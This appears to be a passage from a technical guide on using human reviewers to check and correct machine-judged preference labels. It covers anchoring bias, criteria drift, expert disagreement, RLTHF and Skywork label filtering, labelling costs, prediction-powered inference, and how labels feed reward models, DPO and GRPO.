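Here δ allows for honest changes of mind. With δ = 0.1, a reviewer who pays attention 90% of the time repeats about 90% of labels, and one who pays attention 60% of the time repeats 77%. On 20 repeated pairs, that is about 18 matches against 15, a difference that could easily be luck. The method also assumes that careless reviewers guess at random, so someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either would get a perfect score.

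### Keeping the machine verdict hidden

Reviewers may be more likely to agree with the judge's verdict if they see it first, though asking them only to correct it where necessary seems efficient. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect of seeing a model's suggestions on 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. For the main dataset, a majority of unaided workers gave only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When workers could see the suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%.

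This also made the model look better than it was. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels hadn't changed. F1 combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4's suggestions rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted them in advance. Kappa calculated from such labels would look reassuring partly because the reviewers had all copied the same source. The workers with suggestions were more confident but no faster, though an extra question about the suggestions may have slowed them down.

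The task was subjective and the workers weren't specialists, but expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' overlap with a model's labels rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see those labels.

Machine suggestions can help reviewers, especially when a question has a right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied 122 items on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people adopted wrong answers more often than not. This is a serious limitation for a feedback queue, where the reviewer's main job is to catch the judge's mistakes.

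*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten forms of assistance for people checking facts in model answers. Showing a model's labels, explanations and confidence led people to rely on it too much, while showing only search results and quoted evidence didn't. But the evidence stopped helping as reviewers gained practice. For the laptop question, these results suggest giving reviewers the return policy but not the judge's score.

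Not all practitioners hide evaluation scores from reviewers. *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends displaying them so that reviewers don't have to switch between windows. This is reasonable when an engineer is looking for the cause of a known failure, but it makes human labels less independent when those labels will train a model or test a judge.

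A team can get some of both benefits by showing reviewers the judge's verdict only after they have made their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of speaker traits in several languages, showed annotators the model's output at that stage, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. In some cases the model was right. For example, it marked an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, which the annotators had missed. If a reviewer changes a label after seeing the verdict, the team should keep both versions, the first to measure how well the judge agrees with people and the second for training.

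The same rule applies if the second reviewer is a model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found that attaching an earlier wrong label to an item stopped judges from correcting 48% of errors and turned 10% of correct judgements into the wrong label. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or to disregard the earlier label, didn't reduce the overall effect.

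### Criteria that change during grading

Even careful reviewers may not know exactly what they want until they have read some answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. Five changed their criteria while grading, a pattern the researchers call "criteria drift".

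Some changes added a rule when a new kind of bad answer turned up, and others reinterpreted an existing rule. For example, two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept answers in which most items were proper nouns. Some answers they had already rejected would have passed under the new rule.

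One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This is good practice for measuring agreement, but training on such grades would teach the model a standard that the reviewer no longer holds. Shankar and colleagues compare the problem to teachers revising a marking scheme partway through a pile of essays, and suggest regrading after a change. They also doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because participants adapted them to the answers they were grading, and new answers keep coming in. The sessions lasted little more than an hour, so the study can't show how long criteria keep changing.

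A team can reduce relabeling by starting with a pilot. One participant thought everybody should look at 20 answers before choosing criteria. After the pilot, the team would revise the criteria, label the main batch under a fixed version and relabel the pilot items. If the criteria change again, the version number on each label shows whether it is out of date.

Later work has tested how to turn experts' knowledge into better instructions. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with two experts' early guide for labelling tutoring sessions. Six language models used it to label 6,595 remarks, and the researchers picked out cases on which the models disagreed strongly. They then compared three ways of using experts to improve the guide:

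- experts edited revisions that a model had proposed
- experts answered a model's questions about unclear rules
- experts labelled the disputed cases and gave their reasons, and a model rewrote the guide from these

Labelling with reasons worked best. Models using the resulting guide matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the best version of the question method and 57.8% for a guide the experts had spent six months refining by hand. Two automatic methods for improving prompts, which had no expert labels to work from, did worse than the unrevised guide. A comment box in a review tool is therefore worth the extra time, because the reasons can improve the judge's prompt as well as explain a single label. But even the best guide left the models wrong on about a third of the remarks, so it wouldn't remove the need for review.

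### When experts disagree

Better instructions won't settle every disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 model answers to invented mental-health prompts. Each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. They trained together for 90 minutes, then worked separately without knowing which model wrote each answer.

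The three psychiatrists' agreement was poor on all eight factors. The study measured it with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers. By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and the ICCs for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging the psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.22 to 0.56, still below the 0.60 that counts as good.

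The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist thought it enough that the answer wasn't presented as therapy and recommended professional help. Both understood the rubric but disagreed about what an AI system owes its users.

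The psychiatrists also differed in their general approach. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another asked whether the answer would lead the person to seek help, and the third gave most weight to cultural context. They disagreed more on answers about suicide and hallucinations than on those about ADHD, so the labels were least reliable where mistakes could do the most damage.

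These results need some caution because the study had only three raters and the paper describes its harm scale in two incompatible ways. It first gives 5 as the best score on every factor, then takes a high harm score to mean more harm. This inconsistency casts doubt on the claim that the strictest psychiatrist also saw the most danger, but not on the finding about boundaries.

Part of the disagreement might also disappear in preference data, because the ICC used in the study counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. If one psychiatrist scores two answers 5 and 4 and another scores them 3 and 2, their scores differ, but both prefer the first answer. Strictness doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though. A psychiatrist who gives almost every answer a 2 for boundaries has no preference between most of them on that factor, while a colleague may have a clear one.

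Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can resolve such cases, because it would require an expert to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. They add that longer training might only teach the group to conform. They recommend measuring agreement on each factor separately, asking experts to state their approach before they start, and keeping the ratings from different approaches apart. Their argument is convincing for the boundaries factor, but not for the laptop question, where one reviewer had the wrong return period. The adjudicator therefore needs to be able to record "reasonable people differ" as an outcome. The company must still decide whether its assistant gives an explicit reminder, and it is better to decide this openly than to let the answer depend on an average of the ratings.

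### Combining ratings

Majority voting usually improves accuracy on factual questions. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, individual unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, with about 5.5 ratings per item. If their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote of five such raters would be right about 90% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that the raters tended to get the same items wrong, and extra votes do little to correct shared mistakes.

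For matters of taste or values, a majority vote discards how much the reviewers disagreed. Suppose five reviewers split 3–2 in favour of answer A. If the team trains a reward model on all five votes, the loss for that pair is lowest when the model predicts a 60% preference for A, or a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the team keeps only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training treats a narrow split like a unanimous choice. Even with all five votes, the team can't tell whether every reviewer was unsure or two groups held firm and opposite views. To find out, it needs the reviewers' reasons, or at least ratings on a finer scale.

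Finer scales also allow better ways of combining ratings. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used the answers of a few people in one group to predict how another group had answered, and compared two methods: a simple average adjusted towards a prior estimate, and a model trained on earlier questions. The two methods did about equally well with yes/no answers. To be as accurate as the adjusted average, the trained model needed about 44% fewer people with five-point answers and about 54% fewer with 11-point answers.

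This is because averaging ignores part of each rating. To estimate how many people would give a 3 or less, it counts only whether each rating is 3 or less, so a 1 and a 3 have the same effect. A trained model can use the difference, but it needs many earlier questions with plenty of ratings each. A team with 131 pairs and two reviewers doesn't have that much data. The study also tested attitudes, not judgements of model answers.

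Some evidence also favors simpler scales. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement between people and judges rose by about 20 percentage points when graders marked each criterion as met or not met, with no option for partial credit. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grades more informative. However, much of the rise may come from having fewer categories, because the paper measures agreement with an F1 score averaged over them. Random guessing among equally common categories would score about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three.

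Reviewers could rate preference pairs on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. If they use the middle points inconsistently, the team can merge those points later, but it can't recover the strength of a preference from a plain choice of A or B.

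## Which items people should label and what their labels add

The invented team sends people the 110 pairs with narrow score margins. But judges also make mistakes on pairs with wide margins, and in some narrow pairs the answers are equally good, so careful human review of those pairs changes little. Reviewers could correct more labels in the same time if the team could predict which machine labels are wrong. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues proposed learning which items to send to people and which to leave to a model. Two systems from 2025 use a reward model to choose items for people. One selects machine labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions, and the other selects pairs similar to those the reward model gets wrong.

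### Looking for labels that don't fit

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start with a judge such as GPT-4o, which picks a winner in every pair by following written criteria. They train a reward model on all of these labels, then use it to score the same pairs. For each pair they calculate the difference

Δ = r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)

where y_chosen is the answer that the judge preferred. If Δ is large and positive, the reward model strongly agrees with the judge. If Δ is negative, it prefers the other answer.

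A reward model's scores can contradict some of its training labels because the model fits one scoring rule to all of them. Suppose the judge preferred the more polite answer in 1,000 pairs and the ruder one in 20 similar pairs. The reward model will probably learn to reward politeness, and the 20 exceptions will get a low or negative Δ. Some of those exceptions are probably the judge's mistakes.

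Xu and colleagues sort the pairs from the highest Δ to the lowest and plot them as a curve. The curve bends sharply at two points, which they call the "elbow" (near the high end) and the "knee" (near the low end). They then find a third point, the "reflection point", by reversing the sign of Δ at the elbow. If the elbow is at 3, the reflection point is at −3. These points determine what happens to each label:

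| Position on the curve | Reward model's view of the judge's label | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Above the elbow | strong agreement | keep the label |
| Between elbow and knee | weaker agreement | keep part of this region for training |
| Between knee and reflection point | little agreement, or mild disagreement | people label these pairs, starting at the reflection point |
| Below the reflection point | strong disagreement | flip the label without human review |

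With the elbow at 3, a pair with a Δ of −1 is a candidate for human review, while a pair with a Δ of −4 has its label reversed without review. This saves labour but assumes that exceptions to the general pattern are mislabelled. If the judge chose the ruder answer because the polite one contained a dangerous error, reversing the label would replace a correct label with a harmful one.

After people label a batch, the researchers build a new training set. They include each human-labelled pair four times and leave out machine-labelled pairs close to the knee, where mistakes are common. In the first three rounds they leave a wide gap above the knee, then narrow it as the labels improve. They train a new reward model on this set, sort the pairs again and send people the next batch. The cycle runs on a random quarter of the dataset, and the final reward model labels the full dataset, including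 that quarter.

### What 6% of the human labels achieved

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% for the reward model, with human labels for 6% of the dataset. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with human labels for 7% of the dataset.

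Those percentages are shares of the full datasets and amount to about 9,700 and 6,500 labels. All the labels went to a random quarter of each dataset, where they covered 24% and 28% of the pairs. The saving therefore depends on having a large dataset that people can leave mostly unlabeled. With only an eighth of the data, the lack of variety seemed to limit accuracy. The hypothetical team has 320 pairs, too few to train a useful reward model, so the score margin is a more realistic guide for it.

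How the human labels entered the training set mattered as much as which pairs people labelled. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues started from GPT-4o mini's labels and ran five rounds. Accuracy ended at 75.7% without human labels, 75.8% with human labels but without the repetition and the gap above the knee, and 87.7% with all three. By the end, human labels covered 20% of the quarter, but on their own they made almost no difference because the uncorrected machine labels outnumbered them.

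This makes the comparison with random selection hard to interpret. Each targeted human label on HH-RLHF raised accuracy by 15.9 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair. But the random baseline, as the paper describes it, mixes human labels into the machine-labelled data without repetition or filtering, and targeted labels mixed in the same way also had almost no effect. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of choosing better pairs from the benefit of giving the human labels more weight.

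Xu and colleagues also trained a small language model with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared its answers to about 4,000 test prompts with those of the same model before preference training:

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
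| Full set of "human" labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels, unaltered | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The paper concludes that RLTHF does better than full human annotation. The lead of 2.1 to 2.4 points is modest evidence for this, because with 4,000 prompts each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points either way.

The last two rows differ because the procedure took its human labels from the existing dataset instead of having people correct labels by hand. The researchers had already altered many of those labels. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as the truth in every experiment.

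They altered the labels because both datasets contain many labelling mistakes, which tend to be among the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people. The altered labels also produced better models than the originals did. But the change made the test easier for RLTHF. It removed human choices that a reward model couldn't reproduce, and RLTHF uses a reward model to find labels that break the pattern. Real reviewers of the hardest pairs would disagree with one another and sometimes be wrong. They would also need more time per pair than average, so 6% of the labels could take well over 6% of the hours. The experiments show that a small number of consistent corrections can repair a large machine-labelled dataset, but not how much human work it takes to get corrections of that quality.

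### Looking near the reward model's mistakes

Skywork AI, a Chinese company, paid people to label preference pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 40 million pairs from public sources, most of them with machine-written text, and tried to find the ones worth training on. The first stage covered up to about a million pairs in eight rounds. People labeled a "gold" set, used mainly to test the reward model, and language models labeled a larger "silver" set to train it.

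In each round, the researchers train a reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold ones. For each gold pair, p is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. The researchers then fetch k similar pairs from the unlabelled pool:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = ⌈8 × (1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5

The brackets mean rounding up. If p is 0.3, the reward model has ranked the wrong answer higher, and the system fetches eight similar pairs. If p is 0.6, the ranking is right but uncertain, and the system fetches four. If p is 0.95, it fetches one.

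Language models then label the new pairs. For each pair, the prompt includes up to eight similar pairs from the gold set with their human labels, and several models vote on the winner. One human label can thus reveal a weakness in the reward model and later help the language models label similar pairs.

Labelled examples in a prompt can also bias a judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" examples shown to a judge that accepted or rejected answers about videos. When most examples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, and measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 points although the answers hadn't changed. A similar excess of rejections had no such effect. The experiment used one pair of models and didn't test judges that compare two answers. Still, a team that gives its judge examples from a review queue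 should balance them, because it's easy to end up with mostly acceptances.

Skywork's second stage used no human labellers. A separate reward model, trained only on gold pairs, checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs. A pair stayed if its existing label agreed with this gold model and with either the main reward model or the language-model judges. The two stages left 26 million pairs. The researchers also trained an experimental version that added the discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

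In a sample of the second-stage results, whose size the paper doesn't give, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter had kept and with 92% of those it had reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. If the 86% held for all 26 million pairs, people would reject about 3.6 million of the labels. Some of those rejections would reflect differences of taste rather than errors.

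Skywork's reviewers gave priority to questions with an objective answer and little controversy, rather than to the hardest pairs, and they discarded a pair if they couldn't tell which answer was better. In many public pairs, neither answer was clearly better. In some, the user had asked something vague and both answers asked for clarification in slightly different words. RLTHF would probably send such a pair to a person, since the reward model would score the two answers about equally. Skywork's approach seems the better use of human time, provided someone records why each pair was discarded.

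### What the human labels added

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested parts of the first round separately, scoring each reward model by its average on a group of public benchmarks. The score rose by 0.1 points over the starting model when language models filtered the new pairs by themselves, and by 2.3 points when people filtered them. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

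The benefit depended heavily on how people worked. In a second test, the same reviewers labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions:

| Labelling conditions | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no new pairs | 71.0 |
| Reviewers saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| They also saw machine-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
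| They also followed the full procedure, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The three sets could differ by up to 0.6 points for reasons unrelated to the labelling, so the labelling may not have caused the 0.4-point gain seen when reviewers only read the two answers. A reviewer who can also run the code or look up the fact adds much more. A team with a fixed budget therefore has good reason to have people label fewer pairs and check them properly.

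In a longer comparison covering all eight rounds, the reward model scored 79.0 with human guidance, and 83.0 when the researchers also reversed labels that people or models had judged wrong. When language models and a reward model filtered the data without human examples, the score was 74.2, and reversing labels barely changed it. The gap probably understates the value of human guidance, because the reward model that did the filtering came from the human-guided rounds.

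Models trained with the new rewards also did better. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four tests after reinforcement learning with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 31.6 and 34.4 with two of the company's earlier reward models. This comparison covers the whole pipeline, including the much larger dataset, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from human labels.

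### Who agrees with the gold labels

The paper also compares several ways of labelling with the gold set. It splits the items into objective ones, such as factual questions, and subjective ones, where the choice may be controversial:

| Labelling method | Agreement, objective items | Agreement, subjective items |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
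| The same, with retrieved human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |

The table measures accuracy as agreement with reference labels, which reviewers made using search engines, language models and machine-written guidelines. For some objective items, a language model had marked the answers as correct or incorrect before the reviewer saw them. This gives an advantage to methods that use similar tools and instructions, so the lower scores of people with no model tools don't necessarily mean that they are less accurate than models with human guidance.

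The winning method has a further advantage because its retrieved examples come from the same gold set as the reference labels. If the gold reviewers tended to prefer short answers to coding questions, eight examples of their choices would teach a judge to do the same, and it would agree with them more often whether or not that preference was good.

Part of the judge's advantage on objective items is probably real, because running a program is a better test of whether it works than reading it, and a web search can settle a factual dispute. The judge's lead on subjective items, 84% to 76%, is harder to accept as a gain in quality, because no tool can establish which of two poems a reader should prefer. That lead may mostly show that the judge had learned the reviewers' conventions.

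A fairer test would use reference labels from people who took no part in building the gold set. Test programs could settle the coding questions, and specialists could label the factual ones without seeing any model's labels. A second team could also repeat Skywork's full procedure to measure how often it reproduces the gold labels. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether 93% is close to the practical limit.

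### What labels cost

Liu, Zeng and colleagues put the cost of a human-labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70. Labelling a pair took 10 seconds to five minutes. A team of fewer than 20 people produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, which comes to about 80,000 to 120,000 labels at a total cost of $8,000 to $82,000.

Other teams may well pay more. Some of the Skywork labellers were the researchers themselves, who labelled without pay. If the $0.70 pairs are the ones that took five minutes, the rate is $8.40 an hour, which is too low to hire a lawyer or a psychiatrist. Two reviewers and an adjudicator would also cost more than twice as much per pair as one reviewer.

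According to the paper, machine labels often cost one or two orders of magnitude less than human labels, so a machine label might cost between $0.005 and $0.05 if a human label costs $0.50. The paper's budgeting example assumes $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a machine label guided by human examples and $0.01 for a pair in the automatic second stage. These are round numbers for planning, not measured prices. The example starts with $50,000 and spends $25,000 on 50,000 human labels. The remaining $25,000 is supposed to pay for 500,000 guided machine labels and automatic filtering of several million pairs, but the guided labels alone would use all of it. Filtering three million pairs would cost another $30,000.

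When a model's quick label is unreliable, a pipeline can have the model reason at length instead of sending the item to a person. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling tasks in online retail that first estimates whether a model's quick answer is likely to be right. If not, it estimates whether longer reasoning would help, and it sends the item to a person only when both the quick answer and the longer reasoning look unreliable. The system treats the person's answer as correct, so reviewers' mistakes affect both its measured accuracy and the data it learns from.

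### Choosing pairs when the judge is biased

The field of active learning aims to get the most information from each human label, which neither RLTHF nor Skywork's rule tries to do. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) adapted the format of a Swiss chess tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar results. Their method pairs answers whose comparison should be most informative, and it did better than random pairing when there were few human labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) adds a mathematical bound on how many labels its method needs for a given problem, and reports better reward models than earlier methods.

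These methods become less reliable when a biased judge supplies some of the labels, according to *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026). For example, if a judge favors long answers, comparing a long answer with a short one may seem informative about quality but mostly reflect that bias. Calibrating the judge beforehand may not solve this, because the selected pairs differ from the ordinary ones used for calibration. The paper's method estimates the judge's bias together with the reward and looks for pairs that are still informative about people's preferences after accounting for the bias. If it models the bias poorly, however, it can do no better than simpler selection methods, or even worse.

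### Why a random audit is still necessary

Targeted review finds mistakes efficiently, but a team can't use it to estimate how common they are. It also misses cases in which the judge is confidently wrong and the reward model has learned the same mistake. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a few of the labels with the strongest agreement, but these checks cover fewer than one pair in a thousand. A random audit gives every pair a known chance of human review, including those that look safe.

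The invented team already has both kinds of review. People label all 110 narrow pairs and a random 21 of the 210 clear ones. Suppose the judge picked a winner in every pair, and people overturn its choice in 33 of the narrow pairs and one of the clear ones. That is 34 of 131 labels, or 26%, but it isn't the judge's error rate across all the pairs, because the team chose to send people every narrow pair and only a tenth of the clear ones.

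To estimate the overall rate, the team divides each mistake by the probability that a person would see that pair. The probability was 1 for a narrow pair and 1/10 for a clear one:

estimated mistakes = 33/1 + 1/(1/10) = 43

The estimated error rate is therefore 43 out of 320, or 13%. Once people correct the 34 mistakes they found, about nine are likely to remain among the 189 labels that nobody checked. This estimate is very rough because the random sample contained only one mistake. At the 95% level, as many as 40 or so of the 210 clear pairs could have wrong labels.

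*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) gives each pair its own probability of human labelling, chosen to make the best use of a limited budget, and then selects pairs at random using those probabilities. A team can therefore focus on informative pairs and still estimate overall rates, as long as it records the probabilities and every pair the estimate covers has some chance of being labelled. If reviewers instead pick items themselves from a list of interesting failures, the probabilities are unknown and the team can't estimate overall rates this way.

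### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Random human labels can also correct an average that comes mostly from a judge. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. The team draws another 200 answers at random from the same run, and both the judge and people assess them. The judge passes 82% of these and people pass 70%, so the judge is 12 points too generous on the sample. The team subtracts that excess from the large-scale result:

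corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

corrected rate = 0.80 − (0.82 − 0.70) = 0.68

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that its estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, provided that the human-labelled sample is random. They also give its variance, which for a pass/fail judge can be written as

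variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the judge's pass rate, n is the number of answers that only the judge assessed, and m is the number that people assessed too. The share of answers on which the judge and people disagree is d, and b is the judge's average excess, 0.12 in this case. Suppose that in the sample of 200, the judge passed 30 answers that people failed and failed six that people passed. Then d is 36/200, or 0.18:

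variance = 0.16/10,000 + (0.18 − 0.0144)/200 ≈ 0.00084

The 95% interval is about 5.7 points either way, from 62% to 74%. The 200 human labels alone would have given 70%, plus or minus 6.4 points. Without the judge, the team would have needed about 250 human labels to get the narrower interval, so the 10,000 machine verdicts saved roughly 50 labels. Adding more machine verdicts would hardly help, because 98% of the variance comes from the second term, which shrinks only with more human labels or a judge whose verdicts match human labels more often.

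A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets. It starts with the human rate and adds only part of the difference between the judge's two rates:

corrected rate = 0.70 + λ × (0.80 − 0.82)

Setting λ = 1 gives 68% again, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ for the example is about 0.64, which gives 68.7% and a slightly narrower interval.

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on three sets of 414 to 494 human comparisons between pairs of chatbots, using the human labels for only a random 10% of each set. In some cases, the uncorrected judge's 90% interval missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should, but they were 27 to 30 points wide. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, agreed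 with people so poorly that they seem to have added no precision.

The method also needs a minimum number of human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier work in which the correction sometimes did worse than ordinary statistics when there were very few human labels. The paper's software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15, and the example above shows why a team would usually want many more.

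For training data, the individual labels matter as well as the average. In the sample, people failed 30 of the 164 answers the judge had passed, or 18%. If the same share applies to the 8,000 answers it passed in the large set, nearly 1,500 of them are wrongly labeled as passes. The correction doesn't show which ones, but it gives the team a reason to fix the judge or review more answers before training on its verdicts.

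## How queued labels change the model

After review, the invented team has 320 labelled pairs, 131 labelled by humans and 189 by machine, but the model has not changed yet. The team can fit a reward model to the pairs and train the policy against it, or train the policy directly on the pairs with DPO. It can also set the stored answers aside, have the model write new ones, and use the judge's verdicts on those as rewards.

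### Fitting a reward model

The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

A pair's effect on the rewards depends on the slope of the loss, which is 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The slope is 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3, 0.5 when the two are level, and 0.95 when the chosen answer trails by 3.

Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the reward model gets wrong, which helps as long as their labels are right. When a wrong label contradicts an otherwise sound reward model, it affects the model about 20 times as much as a correct label on a similar pair. A few dozen correct labels can outweigh one such mistake, but not a mistake that the judge repeats in hundreds of pairs.

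Some reviewers will mark a tie, which this loss can't use. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats a tie as a possible third label. A simpler solution is to count the pair as half a preference for each response, so that the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal.

The reward model then scores new answers from the policy. This lets a few thousand labels guide training on any number of answers, provided the reward model can accurately score answers unlike its training examples. A reward model trained on 320 pairs is unlikely to do so, so the invented team would probably choose DPO.

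### Direct preference optimisation

The DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β · log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to the whole answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The first ratio measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The logarithm of each ratio, multiplied by β, takes the place of a reward. The rest of the formula is the same as the reward-model loss.

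At the start the policy and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and every pair has a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69. A lower setting of β allows the policy to drift further from its copy as training reduces this loss. The formula predicts the reviewer's choice with 90% probability when the logarithms of the two ratios differ by 2.2/β. That is 22 if β is 0.1 and 5.5 if β is 0.4, the top of the range tested in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). If each answer is 200 tokens (word fragments) long, a difference of 22 spread over both answers means changing each token's probability by about 6%.

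Because the loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, it also falls when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability drops more. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the model now writes answers like the chosen ones. To check that, someone has to generate new answers and read them.

### Verdicts used as rewards

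In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt and a grader scores each of them. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for every answer:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If eight answers score 9, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 4, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the best answer gets an advantage of +1.90 and the two worst get −1.26 each.

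If all eight answers score 7, every difference from the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so software usually adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the scores don't change the policy. Eight scores of 2 would have the same effect, although the model needs to improve on that prompt.

Nearly tied scores can be worse than tied ones. With seven 7s and one 8, the mean is 7.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, which gives the 8 an advantage of +2.65. The 8 is therefore reinforced more strongly than the 9 in the first group, even though its one-point lead may only be noise in the judge's scoring.

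Choosing the right prompts can reduce the number of wasted groups. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta first looked for difficult prompts by picking those with low average reward, but long conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty, and roleplay and romantic prompts ended up over-represented by a factor of four. It then chose prompts whose answers differed most in reward, which also gives GRPO more to learn from. The team in the example can use its saved scores to choose prompts this way, though it needs fresh answers for training.

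### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that agrees more often with reference labels trains a better policy on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, and an answer's reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge considered met. Two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, were trained with GRPO on groups of eight answers. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B.

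In the reference setting, the judge wrote a critique for one criterion at a time and then answered true or false. The researchers changed one part of this procedure in each variant. In different variants, the judge gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a true-or-false answer, gave its verdict before the critique, gave its verdict without a critique, or assessed all criteria in a single call.

Two measures indicate how much the model could learn from the rewards. The tie rate is the average share of answer pairs within a group that have identical rewards. If six of eight answers get 0.8 and the others get 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 possible pairs tie, so the tie rate is 54%. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all eight rewards are the same, as when all eight answers score 7.

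| Change to the procedure | Judge's accuracy | Tie rate | Trained policy's test score |
|---|---|---|---|
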